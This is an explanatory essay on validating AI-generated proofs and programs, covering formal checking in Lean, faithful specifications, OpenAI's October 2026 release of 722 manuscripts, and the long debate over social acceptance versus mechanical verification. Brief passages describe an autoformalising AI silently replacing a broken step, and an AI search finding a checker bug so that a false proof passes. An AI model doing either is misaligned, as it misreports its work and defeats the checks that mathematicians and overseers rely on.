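# Can human acceptance validate AI-generated proofs and programs at scale?

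## What it means to check a proof or a program

A mathematical proof is an argument that a claim must hold, given certain assumptions. A computer program is a list of instructions for a machine, and its author usually makes a claim about it too, such as that it sorts a list correctly or never sends the same payment twice. Both can be wrong in ways that are hard to see, and there are two main ways to check them. Qualified people can read, referee, debate and use the work until they reach acceptance, a settled judgement that it is right. Or someone can write the argument for the claim in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. Mathematicians and computer scientists have disagreed since the 1970s over which method deserves more trust, and the question has become a practical one now that AI systems produce proofs and programs faster than people can read them.

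### Informal proofs and how people accept them

Here is a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even. An odd number is one more than twice some whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, or 2(a + b + 1), which is even because it is twice a whole number.

This is an informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose to convince a trained reader. It leaves out steps that the reader can fill in and would not want spelled out, such as why the terms can be reordered and why a + b + 1 is a whole number. Research papers skip much larger steps. A phrase like "by a standard argument" can stand for several pages of work, and only someone who knows the field can judge whether the missing argument would be correct.

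In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman adopts the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's idea that a proof is a dialogue. A prover tries to establish a claim, and a sceptic resists believing it unless compelled. Authors often play both parts, answering objections on paper before anyone raises them. At a seminar, the sceptic is a colleague in the room, and the speaker's answers have to satisfy them.

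A proof's route to acceptance usually starts with a preprint, a paper the author makes public before a journal reviews it. Specialists read it and tell the author about gaps. A journal sends it to referees, experts who advise the editor whether to publish it, and the author gives talks about it. Later, other mathematicians use the theorem in their own work, and if it leads to a contradiction, they go back and look for the mistake. The proof becomes accepted gradually, as the people who could object stop objecting.

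One such case was in its early stages in November 2026. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript in which Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford, proposes a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the manuscript, and Vakil asked others to check it quickly and fill any small gaps. Many number theorists withheld judgement because an earlier attempt by Masullo had not survived scrutiny. Konstantin Kakaes reported the episode in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

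### Formal proofs and the kernel

A formal proof is a proof written out in an exact language, so that a program can check every step against fixed rules. The software in which people write and check such proofs is a proof assistant. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are well-known ones. In Lean, the theorem about odd numbers can look like this:

```
theorem odd_add_odd (m n : Int)
    (hm : ∃ a : Int, m = 2 * a + 1)
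    (hn : ∃ b : Int, n = 2 * b + 1) :
    ∃ c : Int, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. `Int` is Lean's name for the whole numbers, including negative ones, and `∃` means "there is". The statement means that, for any whole numbers m and n, if there is an a with m = 2a + 1 and a b with n = 2b + 1, then there is a c with m + n = 2c. `hm` and `hn` are labels for the two assumptions.

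The last three lines are the proof. The two `obtain` lines take the numbers a and b from the assumptions. The final line uses a + b + 1 as the c in the statement and calls `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic on whole numbers, to show that m + n = 2(a + b + 1).

Lean then expands these lines into a more detailed expression, in which the arithmetic that `omega` did appears as explicit steps. This expression goes to the kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that makes the final check of whether each step is allowed. Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of each piece of the expression and compares the result with the statement. A proof of "there is a c such that..." must consist of a particular number and a proof that this number works. So the kernel checks that a + b + 1 is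 a whole number and that the second part proves m + n = 2(a + b + 1). When a proof applies an earlier theorem, the kernel checks that the proof supplies exactly what that theorem assumes.

If one comparison fails, the whole proof fails. For example, if the proof uses a + b in place of a + b + 1, Lean reports an error because m + n is 2 more than 2(a + b). The kernel rejects a bad guess whether it comes from a person, an automatic procedure or a language model.

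The kernel does not check whether the statement is the one people wanted. Suppose the author forgets both "+ 1"s in the assumptions. The theorem is now about even numbers, but it is still named `odd_add_odd`, and an easy proof of it passes. A formal statement is the claim together with every definition it uses, and it is faithful if it means what the people relying on it take it to mean. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog on Lean for mathematicians, gives another example there in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes down what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that for natural numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the claim false. Lean would reject any proof of the claim, but it still accepts the statement as well-formed.

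For research mathematics, the definitions come from libraries that people review, especially Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics. Checking a large proof takes more than one run. As Kakaes describes in Quanta Magazine, experts first have Lean compile all the code. They then compile it again with independent versions of Lean, in case the proof exploits a bug in one of them, and run a program called a comparator to make sure nobody has quietly redefined a key concept. They also have to make sure the proof doesn't use the keyword `sorry`, which lets an author leave a gap to fill later.

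### The same choice for programs

Programmers mostly check their work by running it. A test gives the program a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. For example, a test might give a sorting program the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. Tests take little effort and catch many errors, but each one covers a single case. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros, which is too many to test.

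Code review is programmers' closest equivalent to refereeing. Someone other than the author reads a change to the program and approves it, normally before it is merged into the shared code. Reviewers usually read the change and the code around it, seldom the whole program. They look for errors and also consider whether the next programmer will be able to follow the code.

Proving a program correct requires a specification, an exact description of what the program must do. A specification for sorting could require that, for any input list, the output is in ascending order and contains the same items, each the same number of times. Someone can then prove in a proof assistant that the program meets the specification for every possible input, and the kernel checks that proof like any other. But the specification, like the formal statement of a theorem, can fail to capture what people meant. If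 the sorting specification omits the requirement about containing the same items, a program that always returns an empty list is provably correct, since an empty list is never out of order. The proof also covers only the program as the proof assistant represents it, not the operating system or the chip it runs on, unless somebody has proved things about those as well.

### Four meanings of "validate"

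Someone who asks whether a result has been validated may want to know whether the claim is true, whether the written argument for it is correct, whether people understand it, or whether it is safe to build on, and these questions can have different answers.

A formal proof shows that a claim is true if the formal statement matches the claim, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain why in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. Formal proofs of AI-written papers often come from autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. If success means only that Lean accepts some proof of the theorem, the system can depart from the text and replace a broken step with a sound one without telling anybody. Bastounis et al. argue that the Lean proof and the written proof differ in OpenAI's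 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. That would not count against the theorem that Lean checked, but it would matter to anyone who hoped to learn the method from the written proof.

People can be sure that a theorem is true without understanding its proof. On the day that Vakil posted Masullo's manuscript, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The Lean code was about 17 million lines long. According to Quanta Magazine, several people compiled it within hours, before anyone understood its many steps. Maksym Radziwill of New York University complained that the point of mathematics is the question "why?", and that the proof does not answer it.

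Whether a result is safe to build on depends on how it will be used. A mathematician who cites a theorem needs it to be true exactly as cited, along with everything it depends on. Someone who installs a program, or connects other software to it, also needs it to behave well in situations its specification may not cover.

### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

All of these questions came up at once on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI put a large body of AI-generated mathematics on GitHub. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the release covered 372 open problems. An unreleased internal model had produced the manuscripts. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Almost all the results came from a single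 AI agent working from a single prompt, according to a Scientific American passage in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an overview that appeared four days after the release, reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a result. It also reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

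Reading the proofs takes longer than generating them. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians who sent first impressions to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), named three of the release's problems that he cares about and said there were at least ten more. He expected that checking and digesting those proofs would take months. At the release's average rate, generating thirteen results would take about forty hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Wilton also thought the release could do great damage to the mathematical community. Other critics, including the computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, attacked it too.

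On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error, a plus where a minus belonged or the reverse. Retraction Watch reported that the error broke the argument in one manuscript, and with it a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October, another 14 manuscripts had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level. Readers had therefore found problems in 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, in four days. Nobody could have read most of the release in that time, so the figure is little help in estimating how many errors remain. The withdrawals also show that one error can affect several manuscripts when they depend on each other. OpenAI's 62-page argument that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions also depends on two other new results from the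 release, both of which Leech and colleagues listed as unconfirmed.

OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many of the release's proofs had been checked by machine. It wrote that it was sharing formalisations of "many of the proofs" and would add more, so any count can go out of date. The company's own figure was reported by The Verge and is summarised in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). It covers 300 "top-line" results, meaning the main results of their papers, out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%. The total was 722 before the three withdrawals. The percentage refers to manuscripts, not problems, and one problem can account for several manuscripts. In *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science take up 73 papers.

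Buzzard's count, from November, is lower. He found 290 theorems with some Lean code, which is 40% of 722 (he also says "around 45%" of the papers in the same post, which is inconsistent). In about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 250, or 35% of the manuscripts. This is the better estimate of how many headline claims Lean has checked, but it is an upper limit. Buzzard wrote on Xena in mid-November that nobody had yet systematically confirmed that the code compiles and that its statements match the papers. He had no reason to think these checks would fail.

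By either count, more than 400 manuscripts had no Lean code, so somebody has to read their proofs. The *OpenAI Math Collection* quotes OpenAI's warning in the repository that some of these results "could have issues".

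## The case that proof rests on acceptance by people

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, two of the critics of OpenAI's release, first made the argument behind their attack in the 1970s, with the computer scientist Alan Perlis. They were arguing against program verification, the attempt to prove by a long chain of formal logic that a program meets its specification. Its supporters wanted programming to become more like mathematics. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) replied that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, not through long chains of formal logic. They thought program verification was bound to fail because its proofs could not go through a similar process.

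### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

Publication alone does not settle whether a proof is correct. De Millo and colleagues cite the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that 200,000 theorems appear every year. Mathematicians ignore most of them, and later work contradicts some. Even excellent mathematicians make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood presented their first joint paper in 1911 but never published it, because they discovered the proof was wrong. People found these errors by thinking about the proofs, without using formal logic.

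In this account, a proof is a message that its author first explains to a colleague at a blackboard. If the colleague is unconvinced, the author rethinks it. A proof that survives this stage goes through drafts, refereeing and publication. These early stages only determine whether people will take the proof seriously, and people come to believe it through what they do with it afterwards.

Readers who follow a proof restate it in their own terms, which can produce a new proof. By 1979 mathematicians knew more than fifty proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers, including at least six by Gauss. Other people generalise the theorem, and if they come to believe the broader version, the original becomes more plausible. They also use the theorem in other proofs and sometimes connect it with another field. When Paul Cohen introduced a technique called forcing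 into set theory in the 1960s, hardly anyone understood it. Confidence grew as others rewrote it in algebraic terms and found uses for the more general versions.

Very few theorems get this treatment, since nobody can study 200,000 of them a year. Mathematicians pick the ones that look simple and attractive. A messy theorem with a tedious proof will probably never become believable, because no one will want to study it.

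One of the paper's examples fits poorly with its thesis. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an algebraic object that records how spheres can wrap around a shape. They exchanged proofs, and neither group found a mistake in the other's, though each had every reason to look for one. Then a third group produced a proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider the problem. De Millo and colleagues conclude that a proof does little by itself to raise confidence in a theorem. But the episode also shows that motivated experts can miss an error that must have been there. A proof assistant would have rejected at least one of the two proofs, if the formal statements really contradicted each other.

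### Why nobody would read a verification

Verifications of even small programs ran to dozens of pages of shallow substitutions. Nobody would sketch one on a napkin or interrupt a colleague to explain it, so people would never restate verifications, generalise them or borrow their ideas. A programmer could therefore only believe a verification blindly or not at all. In the authors' analogy, a specification corresponds to a theorem and the program corresponds to its proof, since programmers do read and reuse programs. The verification corresponds to the complete formal derivation that mathematicians imagine behind a proof but never write down.

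De Millo and colleagues considered letting a machine do the reading. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line verification and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer knows the program meets its specification, but not how it will behave in situations the specification doesn't cover. They also worried that designers who feel sure of a system will omit safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had left out special provisions for handling run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified. De Millo and colleagues also thought that no program of realistic size would ever be verified, but verified compilers have since contradicted that prediction.

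Specifications were a further difficulty, because people's wishes are informal and a program is formal, so at some point somebody has to translate one into the other without a proof. A specification is also most useful as a check when someone has written it independently of the program. In practice, when a program fails, its developers revise one to fit the other, which makes the match between them weaker evidence. Real specifications are enormous. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 rates of pay, including separate ones for uphill and downhill work.

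Supporters of verification answered complaints about size with what the paper calls the scaling-up argument. Researchers would first verify small algorithms, in proofs short enough to read and discuss. Large systems consist of such algorithms, so the verification of a large system would be the sum of many readable ones. De Millo and colleagues accepted that small algorithms could be verified this way, but denied that the verifications would add up to that of a large system. By one estimate, more than half the code in a working system was user interface and error messages, for which no tidy specification exists. The specifications of working systems could be as long as the systems themselves, and could change daily. Changing one line can break a program in unpredictable ways, so they saw no reason to expect an old verification to carry over to the new version. And if one verification doesn't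 help with the next, nobody has a motive to read other people's, and no community can form.

That last step has become less convincing in mathematics. The Mathlib community formed around formal proofs, and its members constantly reuse one another's theorems. They don't have to read the proofs to do this, because the kernel checks each use.

Engineers build reliable bridges without proving that they will stand. As an alternative, the paper proposed that programmers aim for the same kind of reliability, partly by building general components that many people would examine and reuse.

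### Support from mathematicians and philosophers

Hardy had gone further in the 1920s, writing that "there is, strictly, no such thing as mathematical proof", and that what people call proofs are rhetorical flourishes, which he and Littlewood called "gas". His support for this case is awkward, though, because he later called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes that remark as an example of how the profession rewards theorems and neglects the work of making them understood.

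The philosopher Imre Lakatos supplied the best-known case study, in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). In 1750 Euler proposed that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners (V) minus the number of edges (E) plus the number of faces (F) is 2. This works for a cube but fails for a picture frame made of four bars that meet at slanted joints, with the front and back bevelled so that every joint is a real edge. Each bar has four long faces, which makes 16 faces. Each joint has four corners, which makes 16 corners. Sixteen edges run along the bars and 16 go around the joints, which makes 32 edges. V − E + F is therefore 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

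| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |

Euler was thinking of solids without holes or hollows, and the concepts needed to exclude other solids did not exist yet. Mathematicians argued for more than a century about whether to change the theorem or to deny that the frame was a polyhedron. De Millo and colleagues see this long reformulation as an example of the social process.

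The example also suggests that a proof assistant could have helped by requiring Euler to define a polyhedron. If his definition had included the picture frame, the proof assistant would have rejected every attempted proof of the theorem. People would still have had to decide which solids the theorem should cover.

The philosopher Yehuda Rav's 1999 paper *Why do we prove theorems?* makes a different case for reading proofs. Rav thinks that mathematical knowledge is mainly in the proofs, and that theorems are labels for finding one's way around it. Even a faulty proof can provide new concepts. Heawood, for example, used the method of Kempe's faulty proof to prove that five colours are enough. *Epistemic Value of Proof* places Rav among the critics of what philosophers call the standard view, that a proof is correct if someone could turn it into a formal one. Some of these critics object that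 an informal proof contains knowledge of its subject that the formal version lacks.

The most influential statement of this outlook is the geometer William Thurston's 1994 paper *On proof and progress in mathematics*. The year before, the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used Thurston's work as an example, which gave him a personal reason to write. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), people often forget this context when they quote him. Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, and treated theorems as one means among several. As a graduate student, he had been suspicious of results that everyone used and nobody seemed to have written down. When he asked about them, people could explain them or send him to someone who could. He also found published theorems that experts knew to be false. He concluded that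 mathematical knowledge is mainly in the minds of a community, with documents to support it. He wrote that people are not very good at checking whether a proof is formally correct, but are good at sensing where it might be weak.

### The restatement of 2026

Lipton later had mixed feelings about the 1979 paper. The computer scientist Harry Lewis wanted to include it in a collection of classics and told him that a colleague objected to its "polemical overreach". In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) defended a modest version of the 1979 paper's argument, that proofs should explain why something is true and that someone has to ask whether a specification is correct.

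The November 2026 version is much less modest. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call OpenAI's release industrial pollution and attack three "pillars" they think automated proof depends on.

The first objection concerns specification, the problem of faithful statements. Readers have to study the definitions that an AI system chose before they can learn anything from its result. This objection is sound but limited.

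Under the heading of regress, they ask who checks the checker. They say that anyone who relies on a Lean proof must trust the language model that wrote the argument, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. The language model doesn't belong on that list, because the kernel checks the finished proof whatever produced it. They also treat OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts as evidence that the automated process is fragile, but none of the manuscripts had Lean code, so the withdrawals are evidence about unchecked prose. Bugs found in Lean itself in 2026, some of which let invalid proofs pass, support the objection better.

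The third pillar is utility, the assumption that a proof nobody can read is worth having.

All three rest on an argument about attention. Generating a proof now takes almost no effort, while reading one takes as long as it ever did. DeMillo and Lipton think that a company that publishes 722 manuscripts at once is asking mathematicians to drop their own research and work as its unpaid moderators. They believe the community has no obligation to review such manuscripts, and that the producer must show that a result deserves anyone's time.

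They propose that, as a test, OpenAI choose one theorem, submit an abstract for a short talk at an American Mathematical Society meeting, and send someone who can explain the result, defend its definitions and answer questions from the floor. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts for these talks, and acceptance does not certify that a result is correct. But a company that repeatedly presented flawed results would damage its reputation, as a person would.

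The test would take little effort and would show whether anyone can explain the result, but it would be a poor way to find mistakes. Thurston said that most of the audience at an average mathematics talk gets little from it, and may be lost within five minutes and silent for the remaining 55. A wrong sign on page 40 could easily go unnoticed. DeMillo and Lipton would probably answer that the talk is meant to start the scrutiny, but someone would still have to read the proof slowly, and one talk would not check the other results in the release.

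### Is a proof that nobody understands worth having?

The utility argument applies even if the definitions and statement are exactly right and Lean's kernel is perfect. DeMillo and Lipton say that mathematicians value a proof because they can use its techniques on other problems. If a graduate student can't get a new way of thinking from a manuscript, its utility is "effectively zero". A machine check provides one bit of information, verified or not verified.

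The mathematician Henry Cohn takes a similar view in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), arguing that nobody can separate useful answers from understanding, because people who lack it don't know which question to ask. He gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about how addition and multiplication of whole numbers interact. Even if the proof is valid, Cohn writes, it has had little influence, because other mathematicians have not been able to follow it.

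Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the work that a shortcut leaves for somebody later. Cohn finds that AI solutions are often cryptic and full of needless calculation, even when they are correct and contain new ideas. Going through one can be miserable, and whoever cleans it up gets less credit than the person who first solved the problem.

In his own field, Cohn had tried for years to find the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions before Maryna Viazovska solved the problem. Several people understood her proof within days, as Lipton recounts, and within a week Cohn and others had worked with her to adapt it to 24 dimensions. A bare certificate that her theorem was true would not have helped them do that.

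Terence Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, a lecture at Caltech three days after OpenAI's release, explained why the problem is new. In what he calls "Math 1.0", mathematicians assumed that proofs were scarce. Solving an open problem usually took expertise, so they could reward solutions and get understanding along with them. AI has made proofs abundant, and the number of solved problems is no longer a good proxy for progress. Tao thinks that pursuing that number alone now does harm. In a summary of the lecture, he said he hopes for a "Math 2.0" in which AI tools support the mathematical community and the role of understanding in applying mathematics. Grant Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests moving in this direction by giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that a new proof has had.

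Tao's concern about harm is partly about the supply of problems. In September Tao (2026) had written that promising problems were now the scarce resource, because even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Researchers might respond by keeping their ideas secret. Something similar once happened without AI. Early in his career, Thurston proved so many theorems so quickly about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that mathematicians began advising students to avoid the subject, though interesting questions remained. He blamed the exodus on papers that outsiders found forbidding and on the lack of credit left for anyone else. This is one man's recollection, but in it correct theorems set a field back because too little understanding came with them.

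DeMillo and Lipton think Tao concedes too little. They point out that mathematicians have long honoured second proofs, such as the elementary proof of the prime number theorem that Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found half a century after the first proof. Tao says that mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof and that computers can check one, but DeMillo and Lipton hold that an unreadable machine proof isn't a proof.

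That conclusion conflates two things that a proof can provide. In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can grasp and build on. A very complicated logical proof used to be intelligible too, because nobody could construct one without understanding some of its main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede want both before they call a problem solved. But they accept that a Lean proof establishes its result with certainty, and add that an intelligible argument can convey a grand idea and still fail to show that the theorem is true.

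So a proof nobody understands can still be useful for establishing that a claim is true, as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis holds, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than √x · ln x / 8π for every x from 2,657 upwards. Mathematicians can now use that bound without assuming the hypothesis. DeMillo and Lipton anticipate this kind of reply, saying that results that assume a conjecture remain valid whether or not the conjecture is true, and that nobody goes through the literature removing the ifs. That is correct, but someone who needs the bound on primes can't rely on it until the hypothesis has been proved.

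Certification can also save some of the attention that DeMillo and Lipton want to protect. Someone who knows that a theorem is true can read the manuscript for its ideas, or decide not to read it. Certification doesn't remove all the work of checking, because the written argument may still be wrong and most of OpenAI's manuscripts have no Lean code.

The complaint about unreadable proofs may also be temporary. *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who expects AI to be inherently incapable of writing exposition, posing problems or building theories will be disappointed. If AI systems learn to explain their proofs well, much of the utility argument will no longer apply, though people will still need time to learn from the explanations.

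### Describing belief and justifying it

De Millo and colleagues describe how mathematicians become confident in a theorem, which is a separate question from whether that confidence is justified. Mathematicians trusted Kempe's proof for eleven years although it was wrong. De Millo and colleagues call the flaw fatal in their 1979 paper, so even they don't think the proof was correct while it was accepted.

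They also explain that mathematicians who accept a theorem believe someone could in principle derive it by formal logic, although for almost all theorems nobody ever will. If so, acceptance is indirect evidence that a formal proof exists, and a formal proof that passes the kernel is more direct evidence. This mattered little in practice in 1979, when formal proofs of hard theorems were infeasible. Today it is a serious problem for the claim that a proof is worthless until people have read it.

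Thurston was more careful, writing that he was trying to describe how the process works and didn't want to weaken the standard of proof. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1993. Experts quickly came to believe it because of its main ideas, well before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, pointed out that the same experts had said that only the details could be authoritative, and that in December 1993 the details were still inconclusive. The proof did have a gap, which Wiles repaired with Richard Taylor the following year. The experts were right about the theorem, so their judgement had some value as evidence. But the proof they believed was incomplete, and only the repair justified calling the theorem proved.

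The social process can justify belief when it gives people a chance to find errors. A second proof by a different route is good evidence, and so is decades of use without a contradiction. Agreement among people who have not looked closely is much weaker evidence. When an AI-written proof has no formal version, the strength of acceptance as evidence depends on how carefully people have read the proof, and nobody may want to read the proofs that most need careful reading.

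## The case that correctness is settled by mechanical checking

The case for mechanical checking starts from the view that a derivation either follows the rules of logic or doesn't, regardless of who believes it. Kempe's proof of the four color theorem, for example, was wrong from the day he published it, even though mathematicians accepted it for years. Proponents also see a practical advantage in a machine's ability to check proofs that nobody wants to read.

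*Communications of the ACM* printed the paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis in May 1979. That November it published eleven letters about the paper as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Nine supported the paper, some ecstatically. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, one of the two dissenters, objected to treating mathematical truth as the outcome of "a general election".

### A check that needs no reader

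A formal derivation is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. Under one common rule, "Q" follows from "P" and "if P then Q". To check a use of this rule, a program finds the two earlier lines and confirms that the symbols match. The check doesn't depend on what P means, and it works the same way at line 40,000 as at line 4.

The work of checking therefore grows roughly with the length of the proof, though a single step can sometimes require a long calculation. W. D. Maurer, the other dissenter, estimated how long a computer would take to check Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, which derives basic mathematics from logic in 1,907 pages of formulas. Assuming 35 lines a page, 100,000 instructions a line and a 1979 machine running a million instructions a second, checking all of it would take under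 two hours. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis compiled within hours, whereas a person reading its 17 million lines at one a second, without sleeping, would need more than six months.

De Millo and colleagues argued that formal proofs of serious theorems would be impossibly long. They cited an estimate of 2,000 pages for one of Ramanujan's conjectures, even taking set theory and elementary analysis for granted. Maurer replied that a formal proof can cite known theorems, just as an ordinary one does, and that filling in the remaining detail makes a proof perhaps ten or a hundred times longer. De Millo and colleagues also described a computer that could decide the truth of every formula up to a thousand bits long in a simple theory, and calculated that it would have to fill the observable universe. Maurer saw no reason to give up on all proofs just because some are out of reach. Checking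 an existing proof is also much easier than deciding whether an arbitrary formula is true.

A mechanical check also doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. No researcher can verify every result they need, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". If Masullo had written his proof in Lean, the kernel would have checked it by the same rules as a famous professor's proof, regardless of his earlier failed attempt.

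### Two designs, and what each asks people to trust

Harvey Abramson, one of the letter writers on the other side, asked whether anyone would believe the result if an automatic verifier were run on itself and returned "Verified", and why. De Millo and colleagues replied that his point was technically correct but didn't necessarily make verification meaningless. DeMillo and Lipton took a harsher view of the same regress in 2026.

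Designers of proof assistants deal with the regress by making the part that has to be right as small as they can. One way is to satisfy the de Bruijn criterion, which requires that a small independent program can check the proof assistant's proofs. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician behind Automath, a proof-checking system from 1968. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) explains that the proof assistant stores the fully expanded proof as a proof object. A sceptic who distrusts both the author and the proof assistant can write a checker from scratch and run it on this object. The sceptic then has to trust only that checker, the logic and the computer.

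Lean and Rocq follow this pattern. Slides from the Lean project (2026) list three alternatives to Lean's standard kernel, two written in Rust and one in Lean, and anyone can submit another. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one has a bug.

Robin Milner's first proof checker, built at Stanford in 1972, stored whole proofs on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte of memory. To save memory, he designed its successor, Edinburgh LCF, to perform each proof step and then discard it, keeping only the resulting theorem. In *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early parts of a proof to make room for the later ones.

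To guarantee that every theorem had a proof even when the proof wasn't stored, Milner made "theorem" a protected type of data in the programming language. Only the axioms and the rules of inference can produce an object of this type. One rule, for example, takes the theorems "P" and "if P then Q" and returns the theorem "Q", and it fails if the two don't match. Users can write any search program they like using these operations. A badly written program may fail to find a proof, but it can't produce a theorem that has none.

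People who rely on Milner's design have to trust its core and the programming language that protects it. They get no certificate that a second checker could verify. Paulson, whose proof assistant Isabelle descends from LCF, complains that admirers of de Bruijn's criterion treat this as a moral failing.

Neither design protects against a mistake in the rules themselves, as Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* warns. HOL, a descendant of LCF, had such a mistake in the 1980s. Gordon, who built it, recalls that its first rules for introducing definitions seemed "obviously correct", but they allowed contradictions. A user could, for example, define c as the statement "any two objects of type α are equal", where α stands for any type. The statement is true of a type with one object and false of a type with two, so the user could prove c both true and false. Mark Saaltink and Roger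 Jones each noticed the problem. Adding conditions to the rules fixed it, and Andrew Pitts then proved informally that the rules were safe.

So mechanical checking still ultimately depends on acceptance by people. *Principia*'s readers had to judge thousands of steps, whereas Pitts had to judge a handful of rules. *A self-verifying theorem prover* deliberately builds on this difference. It starts with a checker that accepts only the most primitive steps and is so simple that "the ordinary, social process can establish its soundness". It then moves to more capable checkers, up to Level 11, and shows how to verify such systems. People scrutinise one short program and everyone who uses it benefits, whereas a referee's approval of one theorem does not help to check the next.

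Mechanical checking also requires trust in the underlying logic. Lean uses a form of type theory, while most mathematicians learned set theory as the foundation of their subject. Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 that each can be translated into the other if some axioms about very large infinite sets are added to set theory. Someone who accepts those axioms takes on little additional risk by accepting Lean's logic.

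Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, points out that a false theorem can get through only if the proof contains an error and that error exploits an unknown bug in the prover. He thinks it far more likely that people will prove the wrong statement. This argument is convincing for honest mistakes by human authors. It is weaker for an AI system that tries thousands of variations until the checker accepts one, because such a search can find a bug that no person would have hit by accident. Checking proofs with independent kernels is a better defence against this than relying on the age or reputation of any one kernel.

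### What moved working mathematicians

Most mathematicians ignored these arguments for decades. Errors in published work, some of it his own, led the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky to look for a practical proof assistant around 2000. He found none, and computer verification was "almost a forbidden subject" among his colleagues. He described the errors in an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study (2014).

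Voevodsky worked on motivic cohomology, which attaches algebraic quantities to the shapes that polynomial equations define. Spencer Bloch had published a groundbreaking paper in the field in 1986. Soon afterwards Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of Lemma 1.1, which left almost all of the paper's claims unsupported. A new proof that became public in 1993 replaced one paragraph with thirty pages, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it.

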